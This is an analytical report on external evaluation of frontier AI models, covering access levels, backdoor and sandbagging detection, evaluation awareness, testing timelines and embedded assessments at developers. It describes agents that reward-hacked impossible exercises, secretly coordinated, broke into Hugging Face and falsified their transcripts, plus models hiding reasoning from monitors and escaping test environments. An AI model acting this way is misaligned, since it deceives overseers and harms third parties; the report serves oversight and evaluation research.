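A 2024 paper led by Stephen Casper, who also worked on the access levels, argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. As Charnock and colleagues present the argument, testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive, and their results depend on how well they write prompts. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

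Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains one particular six-digit number. There are a million possibilities, so a tester who tries 10,000 of them has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the right one. More background on the model wouldn't help much unless it mentioned the trigger. A tester with access to gradients can search for changes to the input that push the model towards insecure code, instead of guessing.

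Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from open-weight models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model. Deeper access makes more tests possible, but the evaluator still has to be able to use it. In the AuditBench experiments described above, an AI agent looking for hidden behaviours did best with black-box tools.

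Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the audit institute AVERI, bases its case on evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Black-box testers can detect this from the chain of thought only if the model mentions it. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for stated awareness.

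Apollo Research also describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3 as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert misconduct rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

This is good evidence that awareness of a test changed o3's behaviour. However, the researchers only needed to edit the chain of thought, which a developer could permit without revealing any activations. Charnock and colleagues list viewing the chain of thought as a form of access, but not editing it. Editing should be added to the list, probably at AL2.

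Apollo Research wants evaluators to have, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It would add access to activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging. It also asks for parity, meaning that outsiders should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research would benefit from these rules, since it sells or supplies this kind of testing. But parity is a reasonable starting point for negotiations, because the company has already built the tools and evidently finds them useful.

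### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured what deeper access adds by training small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied each auditor's size, its number of queries and the depth of its access to the model. They use "compute" to mean the auditor's size, so their results do not show how much computing power a test of hacking or biology would need.

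The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. With all but the smallest auditors, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the unfairness is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, and more outputs give better estimates of both.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.50), however many queries it made. Seeing more of the model's calculations helped, because they are harder to fake than the answer alone. The model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the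 layer nearest the input 0.05.

The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

| What the auditor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A developer worried about its secrets could therefore give auditors access to only that layer, at least for this task. The benefit also varied between models. With the reply text alone, auditors scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where deeper layers continued to help.

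These results probably exaggerate the value of the hidden layer, because the text-only auditor was weak. It received compressed word counts from each reply, without the word order. A capable language model reading the full reply might have come closer.

The auditors were also much worse at detecting new types of lie. They had been trained on models told to deceive, and they scored 0.99 on that type with full access and the most data, but averaged 0.67 on other types. For one type, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, auditors of two models did no better than guessing. Adding transcripts often made the auditors slightly worse at detecting new lies, perhaps because they had specialised in the lies they were trained on. An evaluator who gets activations should therefore ask for examples of several kinds of known deception to test their probe on.

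Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should set access, data and compute together for each type of audit. A company that won't share its model's internals can make up for it in a fairness audit by allowing more queries, but not when the auditor needs to know whether the answers are genuine.

### The developers' reasons for giving less

Every additional form of access gives an attacker another way to attack the model. For example, a model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of activations. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the list's length, which reveals part of the model's design. According to Charnock and colleagues, activations and gradients could help a thief recover whole parts of a model, possibly even its weights.

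Evaluators are a risk too. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a real cyberattack, and an honest one could lose its notes on how to get past the safety filters. Many evaluators work for several developers. Even if they never copy a document, they may learn at one company how to solve a problem that another is struggling with, and it would be hard to prove that they had passed the solution on.

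To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators temporary accounts, logging everything they open, and limiting each person's access to what the job requires. These measures add work for the developer's engineers. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, need less preparation. But they normally cover the product as customers see it, with its safeguards on, so they provide little evidence of what the model could do without those safeguards.

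Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to create significant security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have set precedents by giving UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. The optimism is more justified for log-probabilities than for fine-tuning, which can produce a model that is good at hacking and willing to do it. A developer can reasonably insist on running the fine-tuning on its own servers and deleting the resulting model, but it has a weaker case for refusing altogether, particularly if it plans to sell fine-tuning to customers.

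### How long evaluators get

The Substack author miclchen used AI help and spot checks to compile *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Its entries for UK AISI and Apollo Research on Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card. The other rows below rely on the list's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

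| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began seven days before release |
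| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two or three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; testing time not given |
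| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 may agree, since three weeks contain 15 working days. For Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues give both "less than a week" and one week. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

All the precise figures in the table fall short of the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6. The table does not show a steady fall in testing time, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024. But many companies disclose nothing, and Google's only entry is more than two years old.

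According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones, build suitable scaffolding or repeat runs that failed. A rushed test is therefore more likely to underestimate a model. After its three days with Opus 4.6, UK AISI noted that it had tested a limited number of scenarios, and only for sabotage of AI safety research. A drawback of longer tests is that they give the developer more time to change the model before release.

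Anthropic's own staff also ran short of time, and they used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results. The company did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

### What Apollo Research said about Opus 4.6

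Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In a statement it wrote with Anthropic for the system card, Apollo says it saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing but observed "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness". It did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and warns against treating its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

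Apollo Research found nothing egregious, but it said that better experiments would take time, and the release was less than two weeks away. It would be wrong to cite this as a clean result, though Apollo Research also did not say that the model was untestable.

In UK AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. This seems to differ from the other organisation's finding, but the two used different tests, so both can be correct. Opus 4.6 was still better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5.

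Anthropic's own researchers could investigate this by steering, as they had with Sonnet 4.5. When they suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, certain kinds of misconduct increased somewhat. That May, Apollo Research published a request for parity, which would give outside evaluators the same tool.

### METR's study of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, shows what evaluators can do with wider access and no release date to meet. The study, mentioned earlier, examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared the raw chain of thought of their most capable internal models. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

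METR's summary of the study does not mention activations, weights or fine-tuning, so the access was unusual for its range of information rather than its technical depth. That suited a study of whether agents could run unnoticed, because activations would not show who was monitoring the agents.

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, roughly the 20 business days that the Code suggests, though METR had four companies to cover. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

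The report opens with a statement that the companies removed no information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is more informative than leaving redactions unexplained, but it depends on METR's judgement of what was important. METR acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its claims, and that its threshold for objecting was fairly high.

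METR discloses other compromises. Any company could have withdrawn from the study without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly because it needs to keep working with them. Readers therefore can't use the report to tell which of the four companies is safest, or whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

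*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes taking part in an evaluation from controlling it. In a joint test by government institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. METR had much more control because it ran its own tests and drew its own conclusions, though it still depended on each company's willingness to keep taking part.

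### Matching a claim to the least access

Suppose a developer says that its new model "does not hide its abilities". The claim is too vague to test, so the evaluator narrows it to the claim that the model scores about as well as it can on a set of hacking challenges. The evaluator has 150 challenges with known solutions. It sets aside 50 for later and runs the model on the other 100. The model solves 20 of them.

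Black-box access to the final model can't show whether it was unable to do the other 80 or held back. Testing a version that doesn't refuse rules out refusal as an explanation. The raw chain of thought may also contain a plan to fail on purpose. If the plan is clear, it disproves the claim, and the evaluator can stop there. Finding no such plan would not confirm the claim, because a model can act on a reason that it never writes down.

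The evaluator therefore asks to fine-tune the model on solutions to the 50 challenges it set aside. After this training, the model's score on the other 100 rises from 20 to 55 per cent. The standard errors are 4 points before and 5 points after, so chance can't explain the rise. The training might have taught the model to hack, so the evaluator gives the same training to an older model that also started at 20 per cent and had shown no sign of recognising tests. The older model reaches only 26 per cent. Since the 50 examples taught it so little, the new model probably had most of the skill already, and the developer's claim looks false. If both models had reached about 26 per cent, the evaluator could have reported that it found no sign of hidden ability in this subject.

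To test the claim properly, the evaluator therefore needs at least a version of the model without refusals, the raw chain of thought and the ability to fine-tune the model on its own data. That is part of AL1 and one item from AL2. The evaluator should also see the model's background instructions, in case they include one to avoid hacking, and ask whether the training data included the challenges. It doesn't need the weights. If nobody knew the solutions, there would be nothing to fine-tune on, so the evaluator would want activations. It would then rely on a probe that might miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

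The evaluator might need a week for the first runs, a week to fine-tune both models and two weeks to repeat failed runs and read transcripts, which adds up to the Code's 20 business days. If it had only three days, it could probably report the 20 per cent and not much else.

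## Placing evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working through an API learns little about what a model does inside the company that made it, even with 20 business days and a version without refusals. To learn that, the evaluator has to see how staff use the model, which systems it can reach and who monitors it. Embedded assessments are meant to show this by having outsiders work with the developer's internal systems, documents and staff, usually in its offices.

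### What a test of the finished model misses

Some training faults are hard to detect in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, mentions an error that Anthropic reported in its own training. In 8 per cent of training episodes, the reward depended partly on what the model wrote in its private reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns rewards instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing, which may mislead anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning. An outside evaluator who tested only the finished model would probably miss the error, but might find it directly if given access to the training records.

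Other risks depend on what the company lets a model access. Some internal agents can reach model weights, the company's code or the systems that test other models, so the same model could be fairly safe in one company and dangerous in another. A developer could copy its internal set-up for a remote evaluator, but the evaluator would struggle to check that the copy was accurate, and the copy would go out of date whenever staff changed a tool or permission.

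A company's summary figures can also obscure gaps in its monitoring. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. If a company runs 10 million agent sessions a month and monitors all but 0.1 per cent, 10,000 sessions go unmonitored, and these could include every hacking test, which is some of its most dangerous work. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

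Working on site can be safer too. A remote evaluator with deep access needs credentials that work over the internet, which a thief could steal. An evaluator on site can use the company's computers in a locked room. However, visitors overhear conversations and see screens that have nothing to do with their task, so the company has less control over what they learn.

Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where American law provides for their visits, but AI evaluators need an invitation from the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that letting evaluators in exposes a company to legal and reputational risks it could avoid by keeping them out.

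### From scope to follow-up

Charnock and colleagues propose that the company and the evaluators settle seven questions before the evaluators arrive: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, on what terms, what to publish, and whom to alert about a serious problem.

Their starting scope would cover the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends). Each of these areas needs narrowing. An assessment of monitoring, for example, should establish whether the monitor covers the risky work, whether it detects misconduct, and whether anybody responds in time. Even a monitor that detects misconduct well could be useless if nobody read its alerts over a weekend.

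Evaluators need information from running systems, documents and people so that they can check each source against the others. An engineer may believe that staff review every alert within a day, while the log shows an average wait of three days. Evaluators could then send a harmless test alert to see how long a review takes now. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If the developer refuses a request, it should tell the evaluators why.

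Visits can be fixed in length, flexible or continuous. A fixed visit is easiest to plan, but it ends on schedule even if the evaluators have just found something alarming. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because developers keep changing their agents and monitors. They would add a separate investigation after any serious incident, and they list unannounced inspections as an option, which would give a company no time to prepare.

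Continuous assessment is a good aim, but the field probably has too few evaluators for it. If five developers each hosted six evaluators all year, they would need 30 people, equivalent to more than half of METR's staff. Charnock and colleagues accept regular visits of flexible length as a temporary substitute.

The terms should cover access, security, legal protection and the evaluator's independence. Evaluators who don't settle access beforehand have to negotiate it during their limited time on site. Both sides also need to agree in advance on what the evaluators may publish, which could range from a bare statement that the visit took place to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter.

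Finally, to make sure someone acts on the findings, Charnock and colleagues would make a named senior employee responsible for the developer's response. They would send serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body, such as the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. In time, they would also involve a government agency if the company's own bodies failed to act. The developer would publish the recommendations it accepts and a plan for carrying them out, then report on its progress. The evaluators would test whether the fixes work, so that outsiders don't have to take the developer's word for it.

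### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

According to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place at Anthropic. METR sent one employee there for three weeks to attack part of the company's systems for monitoring and restricting its AI agents, and published its findings on 26 March 2026.

The visit uncovered the new vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester with only API access would have been very unlikely to find it. This supports the case for working inside the company.

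One person could examine only part of the monitoring system in three weeks. METR's account also doesn't mention any test of whether alerts reached a human reviewer or how quickly the reviewer responded. Someone should test the human-review stage, since Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done so extensively.

### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents that received these often looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

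OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. The first visit ran from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August because it had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. After noting that the data was incomplete, the team returned on 15 and 16 August and received a fuller set of transcripts.

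The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues report 1.2 million message board entries, so the two counts probably measure different things.

The chains of thought helped explain the attack. Records of network traffic could have shown the break-in but not the reason for it. The agents had worked out the answers to their exercises, but they expected the scoring software to reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not built that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

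The agents had also studied how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified actions, all on a small scale. Charnock and colleagues add that an estimated 10 per cent of agent activity was missing from the transcripts for technical reasons, so the investigators had to rely on evidence that was incomplete as well as partly falsified.

The evaluators had far more transcripts than they could read. Three people splitting the transcripts and spending an hour on each would need almost 11 weeks of full-time work, and METR says the transcripts were extremely long. The team handed much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

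The human investigators made mistakes too. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the agents' messages. The investigators first took it for a stage of one of the agents' projects and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had kept to the planned two days, the published report might have repeated the error.

The team could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. This meant it could not rerun the same situation with one detail changed to see whether the model attacked again. That experiment could have shown, for example, whether the model attacked because the exercises were impossible or would have cheated on solvable ones too.

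OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. On 28 July, the day before its researchers arrived, METR had published its view that outsiders investigating such incidents should find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI produced a credible account of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but did not explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

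METR says that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It also considered future access in its study of four developers.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. Each organisation sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

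As at Anthropic, the researchers found several previously unknown weaknesses, including some that could have let agents act unmonitored or exceed their permissions. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and, by agreement, published only a broad summary on 22 October.

By then the findings were three months old. They described the system as of 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The claim may be true, and a short return visit could confirm or refute it. According to OpenAI's text, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors. That would be a good opportunity to retest the old weaknesses.

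### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

Goodfire's work at OpenAI, described earlier, is one of four arrangements that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The other three, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, look more like independent assessments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives further terms.

| | Apollo Research | METR (alignment assessment) | Transluce |
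|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | What misconduct occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved |
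| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI's description gives no length | Six weeks |
| Staff contact | Employees on an approved list; others only after informing OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI offers discussions with staff according to "what each evaluation needs" | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Planned report | Two public reports | Public findings, after redaction | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

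Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly. A model rewarded for cheating is likely to cheat more, so a training run is a sensible place to look for misconduct.

METR will choose its own priorities within the run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This matters because investigators rarely know at the start where the trouble is. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than the assessment METR proposed in October. If the misconduct began in an earlier stage of training, METR might see the result but be unable to trace the cause.

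Transluce will judge OpenAI's tests more than its models. OpenAI relies on those tests every time it trains a model. If they miss a common form of deception, clean results are weak evidence that a model doesn't deceive people.

The agreements allow much more work than the earlier visits. METR's employee had about 15 working days at Anthropic. The Hugging Face team spent 18 person-days at OpenAI, and the monitoring review took about 32. If Apollo Research's six people work full time for four months, they will spend around 500 person-days.

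### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research's assignment is a useful model for other developers because it consists of four claims that evidence could prove wrong. In these claims, "subversion" means covert action against the developer's intentions.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training episodes that rewarded a model for hiding misconduct |
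| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | A test in which a model subverts its instructions |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's records |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model that subverts a task while its reasoning looks innocent to the monitors |

The claim about training is much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose the team reads 3,000 randomly chosen training episodes and finds none that rewarded subversion, and suppose it would have recognised any that did. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such episodes is 3 divided by the number read, or 0.1 per cent. In a run of 10 million episodes, as many as 10,000 could still have rewarded subversion. The team should therefore also search the episodes most likely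 to cause trouble, such as those that OpenAI's monitors flagged or that its staff intervened in.

The value of a clean red-teaming result depends on how hard the red team tried and whether the model recognised the tests. Apollo Research had trouble with Opus 4.6 recognising its tests. With four months, Apollo has time to build better ones.

The claim about internal use needs dates and a list of models. Charnock and colleagues count internal testing as internal use. By that definition, the claim is probably already false for the models behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face and falsified their transcripts. If Apollo Research confirms the claim only for later models, or only for ordinary work and not for tests, it should say so prominently in its report.

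The absence of recorded attempts also means little unless the monitors would have caught any that occurred. Charnock and colleagues cite research by METR in which monitors caught 80 per cent of misconduct on average when they could read the model's reasoning, and 52 per cent when they couldn't. If a model made three attempts and the monitor's chance of missing each was independent of the others, a monitor that catches 80 per cent would miss all three 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³), while one that catches 52 per cent would miss all three 11 per cent of the time (0.48³).

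Some evidence already counts against the claim that reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect this. A model that can hide its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so unprompted, but Apollo Research will have to show why OpenAI should expect it not to.

The team plans one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims. It says both will include the questions it could not assess.

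### The dispute over employee-like access

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers thought the November terms fell well short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They had three main complaints.

OpenAI keeps a list of employees who may talk to Apollo Research's team. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who isn't on the list couldn't discuss worries about a training run with the team without OpenAI being told first. Some engineers will decide to keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

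The assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show whether staff doubted a safeguard that the official documents describe as reliable. Messages written at the time are often better evidence than interviews months later, when people know what the company would like them to say.

Another complaint was that the assessments were too narrow in scope. An assessor with a fixed assignment may have no right to look into something strange in a neighbouring project, whereas an employee can usually ask about it. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". It adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

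Some of the sharpest criticism came from Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees the company fired. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His dismissal gives him a reason to be hostile, but he knows better than most what those evaluators needed.

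OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

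The reply makes fair points, but they don't make the access employee-like. Checkpoints, source code and training data are much more than most outside evaluators have ever received, and no law required OpenAI to share them. A company's Slack also contains salaries, product plans and legal advice that a safety assessor doesn't need. However, employee-like access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, requires only parity with staff who do similar work. An OpenAI researcher studying the same training run could presumably message any colleague about it and read the project's discussions.

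OpenAI could close much of the gap without giving assessors access to everything. It could give them read-only access to the channels that deal with the training run or safeguard under review. Banking provides a precedent, since the European Central Bank's inspectors receive read-only access to relevant systems. OpenAI could also let any employee speak to an assessor about safety in confidence, while keeping its controls over what the assessor publishes.

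Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord and left out Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge because it asks for an independent auditor or evaluator without specifying what access that person should have. Mowshowitz still welcomed the four agreements and hoped they would lead to the stronger arrangement Altman had described.

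In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If even a few of the other incidents were serious, assessors with narrow assignments could easily miss them.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's promise went further than OpenAI's in one respect, because Dario Amodei committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. It named Accenture as the first evaluator. By early October it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. At the time, METR was investigating the incidents in which Claude models had left their test environments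 and entered other organisations' systems.

Anthropic has since given six METR researchers what UA.News calls employee-level access, along with the freedom to publish described earlier. On paper, these terms are closer to the September promises than OpenAI's are. But the same details still need checking, namely whether the researchers can read internal messages, approach any employee, and follow a problem into another team's work.

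Google and Meta took part in METR's study of rogue deployments but have promised less about placing outsiders inside the company. Meta has a particular reason to go further, because in August 2026 it emerged that one of its models had reached the internet from a badly configured hacking test and broken into another company's systems. An evaluator allowed to inspect the test environment beforehand might have noticed the open connection.

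Elon Musk of xAI has expressed general support for embedded evaluators, as has Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

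## Protecting secrets and agreeing what may be published

An evaluator working inside a developer learns things that competitors would pay for, and brings secrets of its own that the developer could misuse. Before the work starts, the two sides have to agree on how to protect both sets of secrets and what to tell the public.

### What each side has to protect

A developer's training methods are almost as sensitive as its weights, because a competitor who learns them can build a similar model without stealing the original. Lists of weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed are also sensitive, as are unreleased models, particularly when the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

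The evaluator has to protect its held-out test set, the questions it keeps from the developer so that nobody can train a model on them. Some of the evaluator's material is also hazardous. For example, a good test of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus may contain answers that would help a person grow one.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) details the developer's side of the problem. It was written for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The taskforce consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access increases individual risks, including theft of the model, removal of its safeguards and accidental leaks.

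Experts rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Ordinary queries were rated among the safest overall, but they still carry a medium risk of theft because someone can train a copy of the model on the answers. Test results were also rated low risk overall but high risk for accidental exposure, which is plausible because people email reports to one another but rarely email weights. Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative. None of their risk categories covers a developer that trains on an evaluator's questions.

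### Held-out tests and the FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how a test can lose credibility even if nobody cheats. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with help from professional mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the work, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known.

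OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and acknowledged that it should have pushed harder for the right to disclose the arrangement. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But readers had taken the score as evidence of how o3 handled problems its makers had never seen, and they now had to trust that OpenAI had not trained on the problems it had access to.

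A ban on training on the problems would not have been enough. A developer that can see the problems can still use them to choose between checkpoints, or buy more training data in the subjects where its model does badly. Both can raise the score by more than they raise the model's general ability.

A held-out set helps detect this, but it has to be large. Suppose a developer has seen 250 of a benchmark's 300 problems. Its model solves 40 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the 50 it hasn't seen. These scores have standard errors of 3.1 and 6.5 points, so the standard error of the gap is about 7 points (the square root of 3.1² + 6.5²). The 10-point gap could therefore easily be due to chance. A held-out set this small would expose a developer that had trained on all the answers, but probably not one that had gained a modest advantage.

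An evaluator should therefore get the ban in writing, extend it to cover the choice of checkpoints and training data, and keep the right to disclose who paid and who saw the questions. It should also replace questions periodically, because each run on a developer's servers gives the developer another chance to record them.

### Leaks through vendors

Several leaks have started with outsiders who had legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody put the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to anyone online. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues describe both cases and note that there was no evidence that anyone had used the folder maliciously.

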